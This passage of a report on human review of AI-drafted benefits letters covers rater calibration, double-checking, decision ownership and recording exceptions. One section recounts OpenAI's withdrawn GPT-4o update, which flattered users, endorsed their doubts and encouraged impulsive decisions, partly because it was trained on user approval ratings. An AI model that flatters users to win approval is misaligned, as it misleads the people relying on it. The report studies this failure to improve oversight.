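The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The first reviewer's *d*′ is 0.25 − (−1.28), or 1.53, and the colleague's is 0.84 − (−0.71), or 1.55, so they differ almost entirely in their thresholds.

Discussing examples can move a threshold quite easily, because reviewers learn how serious an omission has to be before they should reject an answer. Raising *d*′ is harder, because a reviewer has to notice something they used to overlook or learn something new about benefits.

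Aligning thresholds is still useful. If these two reviewers equally share the 540 answers of a typical day, 50 of which are faulty, together they catch 35 faults and wrongly reject about 83 sound answers. If they agree on a threshold between their old ones, each can catch 70% of faults with a false-alarm rate of about 15.5%. Together they still catch 35 faults and miss 15, but they wrongly reject only about 76 sound answers, and clients' outcomes depend less on which reviewer checks the answer.

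The share of correct decisions is a misleading measure of improvement here too. If the colleague adopted the first reviewer's stricter test for rejecting an answer, that share would rise from 76% to 87% on a typical day's answers. But the colleague would be no better at telling faulty answers from good ones, and would catch 60% of faults instead of 80%.

### A workshop for reviewers of AI responses

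The most direct evidence about people who judge AI outputs comes from *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (Badawi, Olatosi and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether AI models that offer emotional support help users think for themselves or make them dependent. Three clinical experts developed a scheme of 20 attributes, such as how directive a response is and whether its empathy is accurate. Seven graduate students in clinical programmes used it to score users' messages and five models' responses, attended a workshop about their disagreements, and then scored a second set. The table shows how often the students' scores matched the experts' consensus.

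| Reviewer | First round | Second round | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 81.2% | 82.8% | +1.6 |
| R2 | 76.6% | 80.2% | +3.6 |
| R3 | 72.7% | 78.7% | +6.0 |
| R4 | 75.6% | 76.4% | +0.8 |
| R5 | 70.8% | 78.6% | +7.8 |
| R6 | 68.3% | 76.1% | +7.8 |
| R7 (excluded afterwards) | 69.9% | 69.0% | −0.9 |

Each of the six reviewers whom the researchers retained improved, by 4.6 points on average. The gap between the best and the worst of them shrank from 12.9 points to 6.7. Badawi and colleagues conclude that the workshop was effective.

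The workshop may have caused the improvement, but the study had no control group that skipped it, so the reviewers might have improved through practice alone. The second round also used different messages, which could have been easier. Each reviewer gave about 400 scores per round, but each message and its five responses accounted for 80 of them, so a round covered only about five messages. One or two easy messages could have raised everyone's results. R7's decline is slight evidence against this, but it comes from one person. Two of the three weakest reviewers in the first round improved the most, perhaps partly because an unusually poor result tends to be followed by a more typical one.

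Even if the workshop caused the gains, the match rates don't show whether reviewers learned to notice more in the responses. Some may only have learned where the experts draw the line between a moderately direct and a very direct response. For six of the attributes, the researchers also counted neighbouring scores as a match, which removes the effect of small differences in threshold but also hides some real errors.

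Excluding R7 also raised the average match in the second round, from 77.4% for all seven reviewers to 78.8% for the remaining six. A team can legitimately improve its review this way, but some of the remaining reviewers may have passed by luck, so it should test them on new items before relying on the higher figure.

Agreement with the experts was lowest, at 73.3%, on simple yes-or-no questions, such as whether a response introduced new content. Badawi and colleagues attribute this to yes answers being rare. But rare yes answers usually lower kappa while leaving raw agreement high, so I suspect reviewers understood the questions differently. If so, clearer definitions would help more than another workshop.

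Writing the manual, calibrating the experts and training the reviewers took 55 of the project's 218 hours of human work, about a quarter of the total. The benefits team would spend a smaller share of its time on calibration because its reviewers work all year, but it would have to repeat it when people join or the standard changes.

### Rater training in examinations and workplaces

Medical schools and employers were training raters long before anyone reviewed AI outputs. *Teaching raters to see*, an article on assessment in the health professions, describes frame-of-reference training, in which raters see examples of different levels of performance, practise rating, then get feedback and discuss their reasons. This is very close to a calibration round. Behavioural observation training instead teaches raters to pick out the relevant behaviour and separate what they saw from what they inferred.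 In signal detection terms, we might expect the first method mainly to align raters' thresholds and the second mainly to improve their ability.

*Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations* describes an experiment by Weitz and colleagues that fits this expectation. In it, 21 doctors scored videos of medical students carrying out a physical examination, and the researchers compared their scores with an expert panel's. Some of the doctors had attended a 90-minute workshop four days earlier, where they scored and discussed four recordings. Training had no measurable effect on accuracy, but the trained doctors marked more strictly. The training seems to have changed their threshold without improving their ability, although a study with so few doctors could easily have missed a modest gain.

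Longer training may work better. *Rater Training in Medical Education*, a review of such studies, reports a trial in which 44 surgeons received either short or immersive frame-of-reference training before rating performance in the operating theatre. The immersive group matched an expert consensus 88% of the time, compared with 80% for the short-training group. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and the review suggests the trial may have been too small. Both groups received training, so the trial also can't show how either would have compared with untrained surgeons.

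In another study in the same review, eight surgeons rated a video of someone tying a simple knot. Those who had first watched a training video about common rating errors were no more consistent than the others. Their reliability score was 0.71, compared with 0.80 for the untrained surgeons. The task was probably too easy to leave much room for improvement. However, the trained surgeons wrote more specific comments, which could be useful to a review team even if the verdicts stay the same.

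Observation training has had better results in research on rating employees. *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?* cites a meta-analysis by Woehr and Huffcutt, which found that this training improved rating accuracy by 0.77 standard deviations and observation accuracy by 0.49. If accuracy follows a bell curve, the average trained rater would rate more accurately than about 78% of untrained ones. However, few studies have tested this method, and at least one was inconclusive.

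These raters had to notice and remember what a person did, while someone who reviews a letter can reread it and open the source, so the gain could be smaller for text. But finding what is missing seems relevant to both tasks. The benefits team could spend part of its calibration meeting practicing this, by having reviewers list what a complete answer needs before they read the draft and then look for each item. This would be more likely to raise *d*′ than discussing how strict to be.

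None of these results shows that the effect of training lasts for months. Weitz and colleagues tested doctors only four days after training, and Badawi and colleagues measured improvement in a single round after the workshop. The benefits team could check by giving its reviewers a new set a month later, and again after three months. If their thresholds have drifted apart but their *d*′ values haven't changed, a short discussion of examples may be enough. A lower *d*′ would suggest that they have stopped looking for something or that the AI system has begun to make new kinds of errors.

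### Reasons to keep some disagreement

Training can reduce differences between raters but doesn't remove them, and not all of these differences are harmful, according to *The do's, don'ts and don't knows of direct observation of clinical skills*, a set of guidelines for medical teachers. For example, an expert in patient-centred interviewing may concentrate on how a student talks to the patient and pay little attention to the rest of the consultation. This makes the expert a poor sole examiner but a valuable addition to a panel whose other members would overlook the conversation.

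In the study of Nature-family papers, human reviewers of the same paper disagreed mostly by noticing different problems. Kim and colleagues paired criticisms from different reviewers and counted a pair as matching if both made the same objection to the same part of the paper. About 3% of the pairs from two human reviewers matched, and only about a quarter of one human reviewer's criticisms had a counterpart in another's review. The scientists still judged most of the human criticisms correct, including 92% of those from the best-rated reviewer of each paper.

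The AI reviewers, three leading models from late 2025, resembled each other much more. About 21% of the pairs of criticisms from two AI reviewers matched, compared with 5% of the pairs from an AI and a human reviewer. Part of this gap arises because the AI reviewers could list at most five criticisms, and longer lists produce more pairs that don't match. For example, if a quarter of the criticisms on each list have one counterpart on the other, about 3% of pairs match for two lists of nine and about 6% for two lists of four. Even 6% is far below 21%, so the models do seem to have looked for similar problems, and a team that took their agreement as independent confirmation would be too confident.

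The same danger exists with people who have learned to judge alike. Suppose two reviewers each miss 30% of faults and both check every answer. Together they overlook only 9% of the faults if their misses are independent, but 30%, the same as one reviewer alone, if they always miss the same ones. Real reviewers will fall somewhere in between, and calibration can make their misses overlap more if it teaches everyone to look in the same places.

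But the benefits team normally has one reviewer per answer, so a client gains nothing from another reviewer's different strengths. When reviewers would disagree about the verdict, a client who gets the less suitable one is simply unlucky. Scientific conferences have had this problem for years. At the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, two committees independently reviewed about a tenth of the submissions in 2014 and again in 2021. Kim and colleagues note that both times, one committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

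A reasonable compromise is to standardise what counts as a fault but let reviewers keep their own ways of looking for one. If a missing deadline is a fault, all six reviewers should reject an answer when they notice one. One reviewer may be especially good at spotting outdated amounts, and another may notice advice that a frightened client would misread. When two people check a letter, the team could pair reviewers with different strengths.

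A calibration round can also teach reviewers an error. If the reference verdict on an answer is wrong, reviewers who judged it correctly are marked wrong, and the discussion may persuade them to change their minds. If they do, their match rate rises even though their judgement has got worse. In Badawi and colleagues' study, the experts' score differed from the one most reviewers favoured in about 16% of cases. The experts may have been right every time, but these are the cases where a team should check the reference most carefully.

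Forcing people to choose between two verdicts can also make them look more certain than they are. Chatrath and colleagues allowed four verdicts in their test on patients' records: yes, no, not enough data, and medically ambiguous. More information could settle a case with missing data, while an ambiguous case needs expert interpretation. The benefits team could offer similar options during calibration, so that a reviewer can say that the client left out a necessary fact or that the standard supports both verdicts. Reviewers might use these options to avoid difficult decisions, so the team should check whether the reference verdicts also treat those cases as uncertain.

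Tallam criticises evaluation teams that simply average their reviewers' scores or take a majority vote, because this discards the information in the disagreement. Both methods are common. Among the papers in Mei and colleagues' analysis that explained how they resolved disagreements, 38% used a majority vote, 24% averaged the scores, and 17% had a process for reaching consensus. A team still needs a single decision for the client waiting for a letter. Averaging or voting to reach it does no harm if the team also keeps the reviewers' original judgements and reasons, because it can then return to the cases on which they disagreed.

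## Who decides when reviewers disagree or no rule fits?

Even well-calibrated reviewers will disagree about some answers, but each client can receive only one letter. If the benefits team hasn't named someone to decide what goes in it, the decision will probably fall to whoever has the case open when the queue is long.

### Four kinds of decision

Suppose a client is going abroad for six weeks to look after her father and asks whether her payments will continue. The AI system's draft says payments stop after four weeks. The official rules allow a longer absence in some family emergencies, but the written standard doesn't say whether an answer has to mention exceptions that may not apply. One reviewer approves the draft and another rejects it.

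A decision owner might have to settle up to four different questions here.

| What the owner decides | Question in this case | Possible owner |
|---|---|---|
| The meaning of a rule | Must answers mention exceptions that a client might qualify for? | The adviser who knows benefits law best |
| The verdict on one case | Can this letter go out? | A senior reviewer on duty that day |
| Permission for an exception | May a reviewer skip the second reading because she flies tomorrow? | A manager who doesn't answer for the turnaround target |
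| The power to stop a release | Should the team refuse a new version of the AI system that keeps leaving such rules out? | The head of the service |

Whoever owns the verdict has to be available every day because it can't be delayed. Deciding what the rule means can wait for the next specification clinic, but that decision will affect hundreds of later answers and needs someone with legal knowledge. A manager who is judged on turnaround has a reason to grant exceptions too easily. Stopping a release may annoy a supplier and leave advisers without drafts for a week, so the owner of that decision needs enough authority to accept those consequences. In a team of six, one person may have to hold two of these roles, but the team should at least know which role that person is acting in.

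If nobody owns the verdict, the two reviewers may each leave a note and move on. The letter may then wait until after the client has flown, or a third reviewer may see 40 more answers waiting and approve it. If nobody owns the interpretation of the rule, the next client with the same question may get the opposite answer, because the team has only settled the first client's case.

People who review AI-written code also want somebody to answer for it. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 software practitioners from 31 countries. Respondents did not reject AI-written changes on principle, but their willingness to spend time on a change depended on factors such as a limited scope, a clear reason, evidence of testing, and an identifiable owner after the change became part of the product. The survey recorded what reviewers say they want and did not test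 whether naming an owner reduces the number of problems reviewers miss.

### Settling a disagreement

In *AEGIX PULSE*, a study of AI-written marketing posts, Zhao, Chen and Chen (2026) used a fairly careful process for settling disagreements between reviewers. Two people independently reviewed 240 posts without knowing which version of the system had produced them. Under rules set beforehand, a post went to a third reviewer if the first two differed by at least two points on a five-point scale or disagreed about whether it broke a factual or other requirement. The third reviewer saw neither the earlier human scores nor those from an AI judge, and their score replaced the disputed ones. When the first two scores differed by less, the researchers averaged them.

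The design is sound, but 201 posts needed the third reviewer. The first two had a kappa of 0 on both main scores. Lopsided scores alone can produce a low kappa, but the reviewers also differed by two points or more 129 times, which suggests they understood the scale differently. The final scores therefore depend heavily on one person's judgement. Zhao, Chen and Chen, who work for the company that makes the system, acknowledge that adjudication did not make the original ratings more reliable, and they plan to clarify the criteria and calibrate reviewers. A team that sends most of its cases to a third reviewer should probably do the same before looking for a better third reviewer.

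When disagreements are less common, a blind third reviewer is a cheap way to get a majority vote. If the verdict is a plain yes or no, a third person can't change the outcome once two have agreed, so only the split cases need a third reading. Suppose each of the benefits reviewers misses 20% of faults and rejects 10% of sound answers, and that their errors are independent. For a day with 540 answers, 50 of them faulty, the expected results are:

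| Method | Checks needed | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 540 | 10 | 49 |
| Two reviewers, reject if either rejects | 1,080 | 2 | 93 |
| Three reviewers, majority vote | 1,620 | 5 | 14 |
| Two reviewers, blind third reviewer on splits | 1,184 | 5 | 14 |

The team can do only 540 checks a day, so even the way of getting a majority that needs fewer checks would let it finish fewer than 250 answers a day. The team could use majority decisions for a sample, or for letters where a mistake would do the most harm.

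The table also shows a weakness of voting. For nearly all of the 5 faults that get past a three-person vote, one reviewer will have spotted the fault and been outvoted by the two who missed it. Voting is a poor way to settle whether an amount is out of date, since anyone can open the source and look. It makes more sense for questions of judgement, such as whether a letter sounds too discouraging, where there is no source to check.

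Discussion works better when one reviewer has noticed something, because they can point to it, but it takes more reviewer time than a third reading. With these error rates, two reviewers would disagree on about 104 of the 540 answers. Blind third readings at 4 minutes each would take about 7 hours, while discussing each case for 6 minutes would take about 21 hours of the two reviewers' time. The more senior person may also sway the verdict in a discussion, as in a specification clinic.

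A senior reviewer who reads both verdicts and the reasons for them can decide quickly and is likely to know more than either colleague. The specialist who settled the oncologists' disagreements in the myeloma study had this role. But a senior reviewer may look less hard for faults in an answer after seeing that a trusted colleague approved it, and nobody checks the decision afterwards. As with AI drafts, it may help if the senior reviewer records a verdict before seeing anyone else's.

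Adjudication starts with a disagreement, so none of these methods catches a fault that the first two reviewers both miss.

### Does a second signature add safety?

Many organisations try to prevent such misses by requiring two people to approve everything important. The best evidence on this comes from hospitals, where two nurses often have to check a medicine before a patient receives it.

Westbrook (2026), in *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, reports that her team observed 298 nurses giving more than 5,100 doses of medicine in an Australian children's hospital. Hospital policy required an independent double-check for nearly 70% of the doses, meaning that a second nurse had to check the prescription, calculation and dose without hearing what the first had found. Nurses did this for 1% of those doses. For 93%, they double-checked but shared information as they went, for example by telling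 the colleague which drug and dose to expect. The records could therefore show two nurses for almost all of these doses, even though the nurses rarely checked independently.

The required double-checks made no measurable difference to the error rate. Observers found 72 errors per 100 doses with a double-check and 71 without, using a broad definition of error that included departures from hospital policy. Few doses went without the required check, so the comparison is imprecise. After adjustment, the results are compatible with the odds of an error being anywhere from 35% lower to 21% higher with a double-check. The study also included too few independent checks to show whether those work.

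When nurses asked for a second check that the policy didn't require, the odds of an error were about 29% lower than when a nurse checked alone. Nurses chose these cases themselves, so other differences might explain the result. But it fits the idea that a second check is more useful when someone has a doubt than when it is done only because the policy requires it.

Westbrook's team later tested independent checks in a simulation with 82 nurses and planted errors. Pairs who checked independently caught 78% of the errors, compared with 66% for nurses working alone. Westbrook also writes that nurses were 10% less likely to detect errors in pairs than alone, which she attributes to social loafing, the tendency to make less effort when others share a task. Because the pairs did better overall, that figure apparently describes the first nurse's own performance.

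If two nurses each catch 66% of errors and their misses are unrelated, together they should catch about 89%. The real pairs achieved roughly half of that gain. Some of the shortfall may come from loafing, and some from errors that were hard for everyone to see. Among nurses with at least five years' experience, detection rose from 63% alone to 83% with a second check. Among less experienced nurses, it was 73% alone and 67% with a second check, a difference that chance could explain.

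Earlier studies were mostly weak. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), a systematic review that Westbrook also co-wrote, found 13 studies and rated only three as good. One of the three linked double-checking to significantly fewer errors, one found no association, and one only measured how often nurses followed the policy. The review found insufficient evidence of a benefit.

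The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American patient-safety organisation, disagreed with how people might read that conclusion. Its *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* points out that all seven studies that compared error rates found fewer errors with a double-check. Part of the dispute is probably about whether to count differences that were not statistically significant. ISMP recommends only a few independent checks, at the riskiest points, and warns that staff who lack time will turn the rest into a routine signature. This is closer to Westbrook's position than the dispute suggests, although she would leave more of the choice to individual nurses.

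Westbrook also cites an American children's intensive care unit that stopped requiring double-checks for high-risk medicines. Errors and deaths did not increase over 40 months and 4,417 patients. If nurses there had also been sharing their results, the unit may have lost very little by dropping the requirement.

A second person can help in some circumstances. In a randomised trial with 1,680 patients in six emergency departments, systematic cross-checking between doctors reduced adverse events by 40%, according to AJMC, an American journal on managed care. According to Bejaimal and Cheung's *Systematic crosschecking between emergency physicians may decrease adverse events* (2018), the reduction was mainly in near misses, so the effect on actual harm is less certain. A single doctor often manages an emergency patient, and a colleague may see the whole diagnosis differently, whereas a nurse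 who confirms that a syringe holds 5 millilitres has less to add.

The second reviewer's instructions also affect how many errors they catch. A summary by ECRI, another American patient-safety organisation, describes a simulation in which a second nurse checked for medicines meant for a different patient. Nurses caught 80% of these errors when their checklist included an instruction to verify the patient's identity, and 15% when it did not. That instruction was aimed at the planted error, so we should expect a smaller effect for errors that nobody anticipated. A second benefits reviewer would still do better with a specific task, such as looking up the amount and the deadline, than with a box marked "second approval".

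Drug checks mostly involve matching a few known details, while reviews of AI text require more interpretation, so the percentages won't carry over. The difficulty of keeping two checks independent probably will, because a reviewer who sees a colleague's approval at the top of an answer already knows the expected verdict. Requiring two signatures can also weaken ownership. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 14 studies, notes that responsibility may shift between the two checkers and that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior. The review also found practical obstacles, including interruptions and having no second nurse available.

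If the benefits team wants a second check on its riskiest letters, the software should hide the first verdict until the second reviewer has recorded their own. The team also needs to say who decides if the two verdicts differ, because otherwise the second reviewer can avoid an awkward conversation by agreeing.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

When reviewers notice a problem, it only helps if somebody acts on it. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic. The update flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened.

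Before a launch, OpenAI ran automated evaluations, had experienced staff talk to the model, and tried it on a small number of users. The automated results generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly report sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while but had no evaluation for it in its launch process.

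OpenAI then had to choose between the testers' impressions and the numbers. In its account, OpenAI says "we" decided to launch because of the positive signals from users, but doesn't name the person or group responsible. The company may well have had a clear decision owner, but an outside reader can't tell whether that person had spoken to the testers about their doubts, or whether any tester could have delayed the launch.

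The user trial was a particularly poor test of this fault, because people often like being agreed with. OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, and believes this may have contributed to the problem. So the trial judged the model on whether it pleased users, which it had partly been trained to do. Willison (2025) thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust the automated evaluations and user trials over the testers.

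That is hard to dispute in hindsight, but the decision was less obvious at the time. Testers may feel uneasy about many updates that turn out fine, and we can't tell from the account how often this had happened. A rule that any bad feeling stops a launch would produce many false alarms. A more practical rule would let testers trigger a short delay, during which someone must find out what is bothering them. A few days of collecting examples might have let the testers replace "slightly off" with a specific complaint, such as "it agrees with everything I say".

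OpenAI promised to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch and to treat problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the user trials looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, add sycophancy evaluations to the launch process, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early.

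OpenAI published these promises on 2 May 2025, a week after the update reached all users, so its account can't show whether OpenAI kept them. The company also doesn't say who gives the new approval. Better evidence would be a later model that OpenAI held back because testers objected to its behaviour, even though the metrics looked good. A sycophancy evaluation alone would be weaker evidence, because it only covers the fault the company already knows about.

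### What the EU AI Act requires of overseers

The European Union's AI Act addresses part of this problem by requiring organisations to give human overseers authority. As adopted in 2024, Article 14 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that overseers can understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

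These duties do not apply yet because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed them. Under the amended *Article 113*, they apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk. National Law Review gives employment, education and credit assessment as examples, and says the earlier date was 2 August 2026. For AI inside products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* says the duties are delayed by 12 months, to 2 August 2028.

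Article 14 also has a two-person rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. With some exceptions for policing and border control, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The requirement to check separately matters because the nurses rarely did so.

The two articles contain less about how authority should work within a team. An organisation could give six reviewers the power to reject any output and still have no one to decide when they disagree. It could also grant that power formally while a manager asks for an explanation of every rejection, and a reviewer who has never rejected an output may not know whether they can.

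### One owner or several

A single decision owner settles disagreements quickly and treats similar clients alike. If one adviser decides whether answers must mention emergency exceptions, the other five can stop debating it and know whom to ask. The owner also sees enough related cases to notice when two rules conflict.

The owner will also get some decisions wrong, and all the reviewers will then repeat the mistake. If three of the six reviewers would mention the emergency exception and three would not, about half of the clients would learn of it. If the owner decides that answers needn't mention it, none of them will. A mistaken ruling is still easier to correct than the separate habits of six reviewers, because the team can overturn one decision and search for the letters that followed it. But the team has to notice the mistake first, which is less likely once the reviewers have stopped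 disagreeing.

The decision owner's absence is a more ordinary problem. Suppose the benefits team has two people read the same 50 answers each day, and they disagree on about 10. If the owner takes two weeks off and nobody replaces them, about 100 cases would pile up. In practice, the reviewers will start deciding these cases themselves, and may continue after the owner returns.

A committee reduces the risk from one person's blind spots, but it is slower, and its members can assume that somebody else has read the case. A small team is probably better off with one owner for each kind of decision and a named deputy who has the same powers. Reviewers can challenge rulings at the specification clinic, just as they can challenge precedents. Once a month, the deputy could judge a few of the owner's cases without seeing the verdicts, which would help reveal blind spots and keep the deputy in practice.

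The team also needs a rule for cases that neither of them can settle in time. For the client with the sick father, holding the letter may be worse than sending an incomplete one. A reviewer could instead call her before she flies, tell her the answer is uncertain, and give her the benefits office's number.

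## What should be recorded when a rule is set aside or a fault gets through?

The reviewer who phones the client before her flight has probably done the right thing. But if she leaves no note, the next reviewer with an urgent case will have to improvise again. And if the advice turns out to be wrong, nobody will be able to tell whether the first reviewer skipped a step deliberately or forgot it.

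### Four events that need different records

At least four kinds of unusual event can happen to an answer in the benefits team, and a single log would mix them together.

| Event | Example | Does the reviewer know at the time? | What the team wants to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reviewer overrules the AI | Changes "you do not qualify" to "you may qualify" | Yes | Who is right more often, the reviewer or the AI system? |
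| A reviewer departs from the written standard | Leaves out a required deadline because the client has already applied by phone | Yes | Does the standard need to change? |
| A reviewer skips or shortens a step | Approves an amount without opening the source because 200 answers are waiting | Usually | Can people carry out this step in the time they have? |
| A reviewer approves a fault that someone finds later | Misses an outdated savings limit | No | Why did the check fail? |

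Overruling the AI is a routine part of review. On the invented day described earlier, reviewers corrected or sent back 89 of 540 answers, which would come to 1,780 in 20 working days. If each took a minute to write up, the records would take the team about 30 hours a month. The software can do most of this recording by saving the AI's draft, the reviewer's version and the time of the decision.

Departing from the standard or knowingly skipping a step is an exception. A person has to explain each exception briefly, because software can't tell why someone made it. In a miss, the reviewer believed the answer was sound, so the team can start a record only when somebody discovers the fault, perhaps months later.

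One letter can involve several of these events. Suppose a reviewer skips the source check because the queue is full, and so misses an outdated amount. A team that knows only about the miss will probably tell the reviewer to be more careful, but also knowing about the skipped check would give it a reason to look at the queue.

### The rule for drug manufacturers

American drug manufacturers must by law record exceptions. Section 211.100 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2019) requires them to follow their written production procedures and document each step when they perform it. The section continues, "Any deviation from the written procedures shall be recorded and justified." This wording was unchanged in July 2026, according to CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces the regulations. The same sentence appears in the online edition's section on medical gases, eCFR's *Written procedures;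 deviations*.

Documenting work as it happens matters because people are poor at reconstructing it a month later, especially when they know how it turned out. Because deviations must be justified, someone has to give a reason that others can examine. The regulation treats a deviation separately from a change to the procedure. Any change needs approval from the relevant departments and the quality control unit, so a good reason for one deviation doesn't entitle anyone to repeat it.

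The regulation is a legal requirement, not evidence that recording deviations prevents faults. Departures are also harder to identify in benefits review. A manufacturing procedure can fix a weight or a temperature, so it is fairly clear when a worker has departed from it, but a benefits reviewer who reads a letter quickly may not know when a short check became a skipped one. A record that adds little work to making a whole batch of medicine would add a lot to a 4-minute check, so the benefits team needs a much shorter form.

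### The smallest useful record

Six fields are enough to record an exception. If the manager let the reviewer skip the second reading for the client with the sick father, the team might fill them in like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case | Answer 4127, 12 March: will payments continue during six weeks abroad? |
| Rule | A second reviewer reads every answer that says payments will stop |
| Action taken | One reviewer checked the rules on absence and phoned the client |
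| Reason | Client flies at 7 a.m. tomorrow, and no second reader is free before then |
| Allowed by | J. Reid, service manager |
| Lapses | With this answer; second reading due by noon on 13 March |

The case number lets anyone find the letter again. Naming the rule lets the team count how often people set each rule aside. The action is recorded because a reviewer who skips one safeguard may substitute another, as this one did by phoning. The name lets the team check whether the person who allowed the exception had the authority to allow it.

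The last field, which records when the exception ends, is the easiest to leave out. An exception for one letter ends with that letter, but a manager may also allow a general one, such as "no second readings while the system is down". Without an end date, reviewers may still be skipping second readings weeks after the system recovers, and new colleagues will learn that as the normal procedure. Here the entry also sets a time for the late second reading. If the second reader finds a mistake, the team can still phone the client abroad.

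The form leaves out severity scores and categories of cause, which someone can add later for the few cases that need them. If each form takes a minute to fill in, 40 exceptions a month would take the team 40 minutes.

### Credit scores that bank staff overrule

Banks have more experience than most organisations with people overruling a model. A credit-scoring model scores each applicant, and the bank normally refuses credit to anyone below a cut-off. Staff make a low-side override when they approve someone below the cut-off, and a high-side override when they refuse someone above it. This is the closest older parallel to reviewing AI outputs, because the reviewer sees a model's recommendation and may have information that the model lacks.

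*Scoring and Modeling* (FDIC, 2024) tells examiners at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, an American bank regulator, how to review overrides. The text is a chapter of a credit card manual and dates from March 2007. Examiners review the number and types of a bank's overrides, check that managers read the override reports and track how the accounts later perform, and assess whether the overrides affect loan quality. The manual warns that a high volume of overrides amounts to having no cut-off. It accepts that the rate may rise temporarily for good reasons, such as when staff don't yet trust a new scoring system.

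Tracking outcomes lets a bank find out whether its staff know better than the model. Suppose they approve 300 applicants below the cut-off, and 27 of them (9%) fail to repay. The bank should compare that 9% with the rate the model predicted for these 300 people, even if only 4% of its other customers fail to repay. If the model predicted 10%, or 30 failures, the staff did about as well as picking at random from applicants with similar scores, since a difference of three could easily be due to chance. If it predicted 20%, the staff were good at finding the safer applicants.

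The bank can't do this for high-side overrides, because an applicant who is refused a loan has no chance to repay it. The benefits team has the same problem. Suppose that in one month reviewers change 40 answers from "you do not qualify" to "you may qualify", and 20 answers the other way. In the first group, 30 clients apply and 24 succeed, so the reviewers were right in 80% of the cases with a known result. Most of the 20 clients told they don't qualify won't apply, so the team won't find out whether those changes were right unless a senior adviser rereads the answers.

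The FDIC manual also warns that overrides can seriously compromise later tests of the model. Anyone who judged the benefits team's AI system by the letters clients received would give it credit for the reviewers' corrections, so the team has to keep the original drafts.

These practices apply only partly to letters. A loan has one outcome that matters most, which the bank will see within a couple of years, while a letter can be wrong in many ways and often nobody finds out. The manual also gives no data on whether banks that track overrides lose less money.

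In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) withdrew its 1997 examination guidance on credit-scoring models and the 2011 guidance on model risk. The replacement, issued jointly with the FDIC and the Federal Reserve, is not enforceable and does not cover generative AI or AI agents. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) mentions tracking exceptions in half a sentence, as one thing that good documentation supports, and leaves each bank to decide through its own governance how to control AI tools outside the guidance's scope. A bank whose staff review AI-written letters can therefore borrow the practice by tracking overrides, but this guidance doesn't require it to.

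### Reasons that doctors give for overriding drug alerts

When a doctor prescribes a drug that might harm the patient, the prescribing software shows an alert. The doctor can usually override it, and many systems then ask for a reason. Hospitals have collected millions of these reasons, and many are useless.

*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) examined two and a half years of alerts at two hospitals in Riyadh. Doctors overrode 4.2 million of 4.4 million alerts, or 95%. For 38% of the overrides, the entry was "no overridden reason selected", and for another 43% it was "physician approved override", which only repeats that a physician overrode the alert. So about four in five entries contained no reason. Doctors typed their own text in 0.3% of cases, and about two-thirds of those entries were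 nonsense such as "CCCC".

The doctors were probably right to override most of these alerts. Two pharmacists assessed a sample of 307 and judged 79% of the overrides appropriate, although the sample contained similar numbers of most alert types and so isn't representative of all the overrides. The software produced more than three alerts for every medicine doctors ordered for inpatients. With that many alerts, giving a reason is another step doctors have to complete before their next task.

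A plausible reason can also be wrong. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) checked whether doctors in primary care practices around Boston did what they had said they would. The practices had already removed many unhelpful alerts. The researchers drew eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers who overrode alerts most often, so the results are probably worse than a typical doctor's would be. They then read the patients' records for the 338 overrides they considered clinically appropriate.

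In 121 of these, the doctor had chosen "will monitor as recommended". The researchers counted this as done if the doctor ordered the relevant test in time, for example within three weeks for a blood clotting test, and 43 cases (36%) met that standard. Of the 35 who had promised to adjust the dose, 21 did. By our calculation from the published percentages, staff physicians, the more experienced group, did what they had said they would in just under half of their cases, compared with about three-quarters for everyone else.

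"Will monitor" differs from most reasons because it is a promise. The doctor may well have meant it, but the software closed the alert and nobody came back to it. Doctors outside Boston make such promises too. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, lists promises to monitor or to adjust the dose among the most common reasons for overriding interaction alerts. If a benefits reviewer writes "will ring the client about her savings", the entry needs a due date, and the software should return the case to the queue if nobody has closed it by then.

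Slight and colleagues also found that doctors chose "other" as the reason for 98 of the full 496 overrides and left the explanation blank in 80 of those 98. In 70 of the 80, the researchers found a possible reason in the patient's notes, so the doctors often seem to have had a reason but seen no point in entering it again.

The menus of override reasons are part of the problem. A study of 10 American sites, summarised by AHRQ PSNet, found 177 different override reasons, many of them irrelevant to the kind of alert they accompanied. A tired reviewer who finds no good fit in a long list will tend to pick the first option.

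### Evidence that some recorded reasons are useful

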